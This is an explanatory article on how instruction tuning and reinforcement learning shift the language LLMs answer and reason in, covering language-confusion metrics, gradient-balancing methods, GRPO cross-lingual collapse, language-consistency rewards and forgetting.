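Instruction tuning in English can also lower a model's scores in Chinese. Xi and colleagues, who made Geely's Chinese version of Llama 3, first tested Meta's own models on summarising short Chinese texts. Before instruction tuning, 27.8% of the tokens in Llama 3 8B's output were Chinese. After Meta's instruction tuning, 0.09% were, and the model's score fell from 9.64 to 0.34. An English summary shares almost no words with a Chinese reference summary, so it scores close to zero even if it is good.

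When the team added a request to summarise in Chinese, the 8B model's score rose to 6.04. The same request raised the 70B model's score from 0.37 to 7.12, almost the 7.19 it had before instruction tuning. The larger model had therefore kept its ability to summarise Chinese and only changed the language of its answers. The smaller model may have lost some of that ability, or it may still have written some summaries in English. Users rarely add such requests, though. On a week of conversations from Geely's Chinese chatbot, only 9% of the tokens in the replies of Meta's 70B model were Chinese, compared with 77% for Geely's version.

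### Measuring answers in the wrong language

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) calls this fault *language confusion*. A model may write its whole answer in the wrong language, switch languages for a line or insert a single foreign word. The paper's test has 7,100 prompts covering 15 languages. Some prompts are written in the language expected for the answer, and the rest are in English and ask for an answer in another language.

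A language identifier checks each line of an answer, and simpler rules look for stray words, such as English words in a Chinese sentence. The two main scores are:

line-level pass rate = answers with no line in the wrong language / all answers

word-level pass rate = answers that also have no stray words / answers that passed the line test

If 80 of 100 answers that should be in Chinese pass the line test and 72 of those 80 have no stray words, the line-level rate is 80% and the word-level rate is 90%. Because the word-level rate counts only answers that pass the line test, it can be high even when confusion is severe. A model that gives one answer in Chinese and 99 in English could have a word-level rate of 100%.

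Llama 3 70B's line-level pass rate fell from 90.0% to 8.0% in Chinese and from 98.8% to zero in Korean after Meta's instruction tuning. But instruction tuning raised the Chinese rate of Cohere's Command R from 68.1% to 98.5%. Meta's next release, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 99.0% in Chinese. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same contrast for the 8B models, with near-perfect rates for Llama 3.1 and for a version of Llama 3 tuned on several languages.

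To test the cause, Marchisio and colleagues, most of whom worked at Cohere, tuned Command R's base model on different data mixtures. The table shows average pass rates for prompts written in the language the user wants the answer in.

| Training | English share of examples | Line-level | Word-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.2 | 98.7 |
| Instruction tuning | 100% | 77.8 | 96.2 |
| Instruction tuning, then preference tuning | 100% in both | 74.3 | 90.9 |
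| Instruction tuning | 90% | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Instruction tuning, then preference tuning | 90%, then 50% | 98.9 | 93.4 |

Making one tenth of the tuning examples multilingual almost eliminated answers with whole lines in the wrong language. It did not help with stray words in the wrong language, or with English prompts that asked for another language, where the line-level rate (the share of answers with every line in the right language) was about 78% with or without this change. Five solved examples in the prompt raised the untuned model's line-level rate to 99.0%, even though those examples were in other languages. The model could already write in the right language, so most of this confusion was a problem with its behaviour rather than its ability.

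Scores from different papers are not always comparable. *TLPO* (2026) also reports a word pass rate, but defines it as the share of all words that are written in the target language's characters. Its response pass rate is the share of answers with no wrong words. If every answer has 100 words and one of them is wrong, the word pass rate is 99% and the response pass rate is zero. A character check also can't detect English words in a French answer.

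### English-only tuning tested in other languages

Instruction tuning in one language can also affect how well a model does a task in other languages. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on about 650,000 English examples from 36 collections about hate speech. In other languages, the tuned model was worse than the untuned one at recognising hateful text. Another version, trained on at most 1,000 examples from each collection, did about as well as the untuned model on ordinary classification and generally better on a test of specific kinds of hateful and harmless statements.

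In that test, the fully trained model recognised harmless statements almost perfectly in every language, but it often missed hateful ones, especially those with slurs. A model that had only become more likely to answer "no" to foreign text would show the same pattern, so the fall is weak evidence that the model had lost knowledge of those languages.

English-only tuning even reduced language confusion on one task. When Edman and colleagues asked the untuned model to rewrite toxic text politely, it often translated the text into English without being asked. Both tuned versions scored higher on this task. One reason English examples affected Qwen3-4B and Command R's base model differently may be that Alibaba had already instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, whereas Command R's base model had received no instruction tuning.

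### Resolving conflicts between languages

Mixing languages during instruction tuning can also lower a model's scores. Hoang and colleagues tuned four models on 1,630 conversations and reasoning problems, translated so that each was available in eight languages. Standard tuning raised Llama 3 8B's average score in these languages from 38.8 to 44.0, but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 68.4 to 67.6. In five languages not used in training, Qwen3-4B's average fell from 71.2 to 68.2.

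The team tried to reduce such losses by changing how training combines the languages' gradients. In the toy model, where the gradients (1, 2) and (1, −1) conflict because their product is negative, an ordinary step along the average lowers the first language's loss by 0.2 but the second's by only 0.05. A rule called MGDA instead looks for the shortest possible weighted average of the gradients. Here the weights are one third and two thirds:

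1/3 × (1, 2) + 2/3 × (1, −1) = (1, 0)

With the same step size, both losses now fall by 0.1, so the language with the larger gradient no longer gets most of the benefit. The team also tried two other rules. PCGrad removes the part of each gradient that opposes another gradient before averaging them. CAGrad stays close to the ordinary average but favours the language that would gain least.

Applying such a rule to a whole model requires keeping a full gradient for every language in memory. Software that spreads training over several processors already handles gradients in blocks called buckets. The team's method, Bucket-Level multi-objective optimisation, applies the rule to one bucket at a time, as soon as that bucket's gradients are ready. For Qwen3-8B, peak memory was 61.3 GB, compared with 85.9 GB when the rule covered the whole model at once and 60.5 GB for standard tuning. Test scores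 were about the same with buckets of any size as with the whole model.

The largest gain over standard tuning was 4.3 points, for Qwen3-4B translating from four Southeast and South Asian languages into English. Standard tuning on translations had lowered its score from 81.5 to 79.9, and MGDA raised it to 84.2, which is 2.7 points above the base model. On the general tests, the three rules gained 1.6 to 2.9 points over standard tuning in the trained languages. But they did not always undo the damage in the five untrained languages, where Qwen3-4B reached 70.8 at best, slightly below the base model.

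These rules can only balance languages that are in the training data, so a developer tuning a model for Japanese would need to add English examples and treat English as a second objective. Hoang and colleagues did not test that case.

### Reinforcement learning and the language of reasoning

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, describes a common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several solutions to each problem, and training uses the *advantage* of each one:

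advantage = (its reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes four solutions to a problem posed in Ukrainian. The two that reason in English are right and earn 1, and the two that reason in Ukrainian are wrong and earn 0. The average and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the English solutions have an advantage of +1 and the Ukrainian ones −1. Training therefore makes English reasoning more likely, even though the reward doesn't depend on language.

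*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) calls the result *cross-lingual collapse*. The study trained three small models with GRPO on school mathematics problems translated into five languages. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 3B on Ukrainian problems, including the share of words in each language.

| Training | Accuracy | Ukrainian words | English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 82.9 | 16.0 |
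| Ukrainian problems | 70.9 | 0.3 | 96.8 |
| Ukrainian problems, with less random sampling | 65.6 | 81.2 | 16.0 |
| Ukrainian and Korean problems | 72.1 | 0.0 | 98.7 |
| Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English problems | 63.5 | 79.6 | 19.0 |

During ordinary training, the model switched to English between steps 100 and 250, and its accuracy rose sharply over the same steps. But the runs that stayed in Ukrainian also improved by 10 to 12 points, compared with 17 for the run that switched, so most of the gain did not require English.

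Harder problems can trigger the switch. When trained on school problems, Qwen2.5 1.5B kept reasoning in Korean, which made up 94% of its words. After harder problems were added to the training, that share fell to 14.5%, and accuracy on competition problems rose from 27.1% to 46.7%. The switch also depended on the base model. A small OLMo 2 model, trained mostly on English, switched in all five languages, while Llama and Qwen kept reasoning in Chinese and Japanese.

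Accuracy rose in both the target language and English, so the collapse is mainly a change in behaviour. It still makes the reasoning harder to check for users who can't read English. The scores don't show whether a model that has switched to English could still reason well in Ukrainian if forced to.

### Rewarding the right language

DeepSeek met a related problem in an early version of R1, which mixed English and Chinese within the same solution. Its developers added a language-consistency reward:

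language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

The reported loss of performance was slight. Scores were similar in mathematics and slightly lower in coding, but the reasoning became easier to read.

The drop in performance may be partly because DeepSeek adds this reward directly to the others. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong solution written entirely in Ukrainian earns as much as a right one in English, and a right solution in Ukrainian earns 2. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) add a language bonus of one half only when the answer is right, so the same three solutions would earn 0, 1 and 1.5.

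Dobler and colleagues trained nine models with up to 8 billion weights, mostly on logic and arithmetic puzzles, in 11 languages. Some versions were rewarded for reasoning in English and others for reasoning in the language of the question. Rewarding English gave better results, but its average advantage in the trained languages was only 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model. The advantage was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French, German, Chinese or Japanese, and it sometimes exceeded 10 points with the smallest Gemma 3 model.

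Models trained to reason in a single language also often kept using it when questions came in languages they had not trained on. They used the training language in 51% of solutions and the language of the question in only 35%. Versions trained on all 11 languages consistently used the language of the question, even when that language was left out of the training.

DeepSeek's language reward did not ensure language consistency in the smaller models that the company trained to imitate R1. In *Think Natively* (2025), the 7B version averaged only 32.9% for consistency across the languages of a mathematics test. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that this model stayed consistent in English and Chinese but not in languages such as Arabic, French and Swahili.

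Instruction tuning on a broad mixture may be another way to make a model reason consistently in the user's language. In *Building Multilingual Bridges*, Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) tuned a model with 3.35 billion weights to reason in 45 languages. They used about 2 million English reasoning examples, but no more than 5,000 for most other languages, along with 4.9 million ordinary requests and answers in 67 languages. The model reasoned in the user's language more than 93% of the time across 60 languages, including some that had no reasoning examples. Adding languages did not lower accuracy in those already covered, and one joint model did better in new languages than separate models for each region.

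Mofakhami and colleagues argue that reasoning in the user's language need not reduce accuracy much. Their results come from a model built to be multilingual from the start, so they don't show that a model that already reasons in English could be trained to do this with as little loss of accuracy.

### Two kinds of training on the same languages

*Beyond English-Centric Training* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared instruction tuning with reinforcement learning by training Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems in English, Chinese or German and testing each version in other languages. The last three columns of the table show how each kind of training affected performance in English.

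| Training | School mathematics, ten languages | School mathematics, English | Harder mathematics, English | Science, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8 | 63.4 | 49.1 | 21.1 |
| Instruction tuning, English | 45.2 | 64.7 | 59.7 | 12.5 |
| Instruction tuning, Chinese | 46.9 | 65.7 | 48.4 | 20.7 |
| Instruction tuning, German | 46.3 | 63.9 | 38.0 | 7.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, English | 62.7 | 85.8 | 62.7 | 30.0 |
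| Reinforcement learning, Chinese | 66.0 | 86.1 | 63.3 | 25.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, German | 71.5 | 91.0 | 62.8 | 26.2 |

Instruction tuning on German lowered the English score in harder mathematics by 11 points, while reinforcement learning on German raised it by almost 14. In school mathematics, reinforcement learning gave larger gains than instruction tuning in every language tested, and the pattern was the same with a second base model.

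Some of these changes probably reflect the format of the answers. The science questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A score of 7.2% suggests that the model often failed to give an answer the scoring program could read. The base model, which had no instruction tuning, probably had the same problem to a lesser degree. It solved only 1.2% of the school problems in Bengali, compared with 63.3% after reinforcement learning on German, which is unlikely to have taught it much Bengali.

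Reinforcement learning on German or Chinese improved performance on English school mathematics more than reinforcement learning on English did. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the model was reasoning in a different language from the question. If so, this language mismatch may help gains spread between languages, even though it makes the reasoning harder for users to read.

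The larger study by Dobler and colleagues also found that most of the gain carries over to other languages, but it did not find that English was a poor choice of training language. On new examples of the puzzles used in training, French scores rose by 25.6 points after training on French and 24.6 after training on Spanish. English scores rose by 25.9 points after training on English and 22.4 after training on Chinese. Swahili scores depended more on training in Swahili, which raised them by 32.2 points, while no other single language raised them by more than 20.5.

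These are averages over nine models, but for some combinations of model and training language, performance in other languages fell sharply on tasks outside the training, even as other scores improved. A developer who trains on Japanese puzzles and tests only mathematics in Japanese and English could miss such a loss.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Reinforcement learning also did better in studies of forgetting in general. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained four Llama and Qwen models to follow instructions, answer knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles. They then measured how much performance dropped on the other tasks and on mathematics and safety tests. Instruction tuning caused much more forgetting than reinforcement learning with GRPO. Lowering the learning rate for instruction tuning reduced the forgetting, but the model then learned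 less of the new task, even with more training. The learning rate may therefore have affected the comparison by Huang and colleagues, who used one 20 times higher for instruction tuning than for reinforcement learning.

The Princeton team attributes the difference to the source of the solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on solutions it has just written, which it was already fairly likely to produce. Instruction tuning usually uses solutions written by someone else. When the model wrote fresh examples at the start of each pass through the data, instruction tuning also caused much less forgetting, but examples written only once, before training, were not enough.

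Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measure how far training has moved a model's outputs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, calculated on the new task:

KL = Σ p_base × ln(p_base / p_tuned), summed over the possible outputs

Suppose a base model gives one right solution a probability of 0.6, another right solution 0.1 and a wrong one 0.3. Reinforcement learning might change these to 0.84, 0.14 and 0.02, a divergence of 0.58 from the base model. Instruction tuning on the less likely right solution might change them to 0.14, 0.84 and 0.02, a divergence of 1.47. Both tuned models are right 98% of the time, but the instruction-tuned model has moved much further from the base model.

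In experiments with Qwen2.5 3B, this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image-recognition experiment, the researchers worked out which correct answers would keep the divergence lowest. Ordinary supervised training on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The choice of examples may therefore matter more than the training method.

Neither study tested forgetting across languages. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether models forgot English general knowledge and Python programming, but they trained them on mathematics, chemistry and using software tools. Teaching a model to write in a language it rarely uses would require a much larger change in its outputs, so the advantage might be smaller in that case.

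Reinforcement learning also can't reward a language that the model never writes. Dobler and colleagues rewarded reasoning in the language of the question only where at least 2.5% of a model's initial solutions used that language. Most of the Qwen3 models that Alibaba had already post-trained met this condition only for Chinese. For the other languages, a developer would first need to use instruction tuning or train on raw text to get the model to write in the language, and that training could harm its other abilities.
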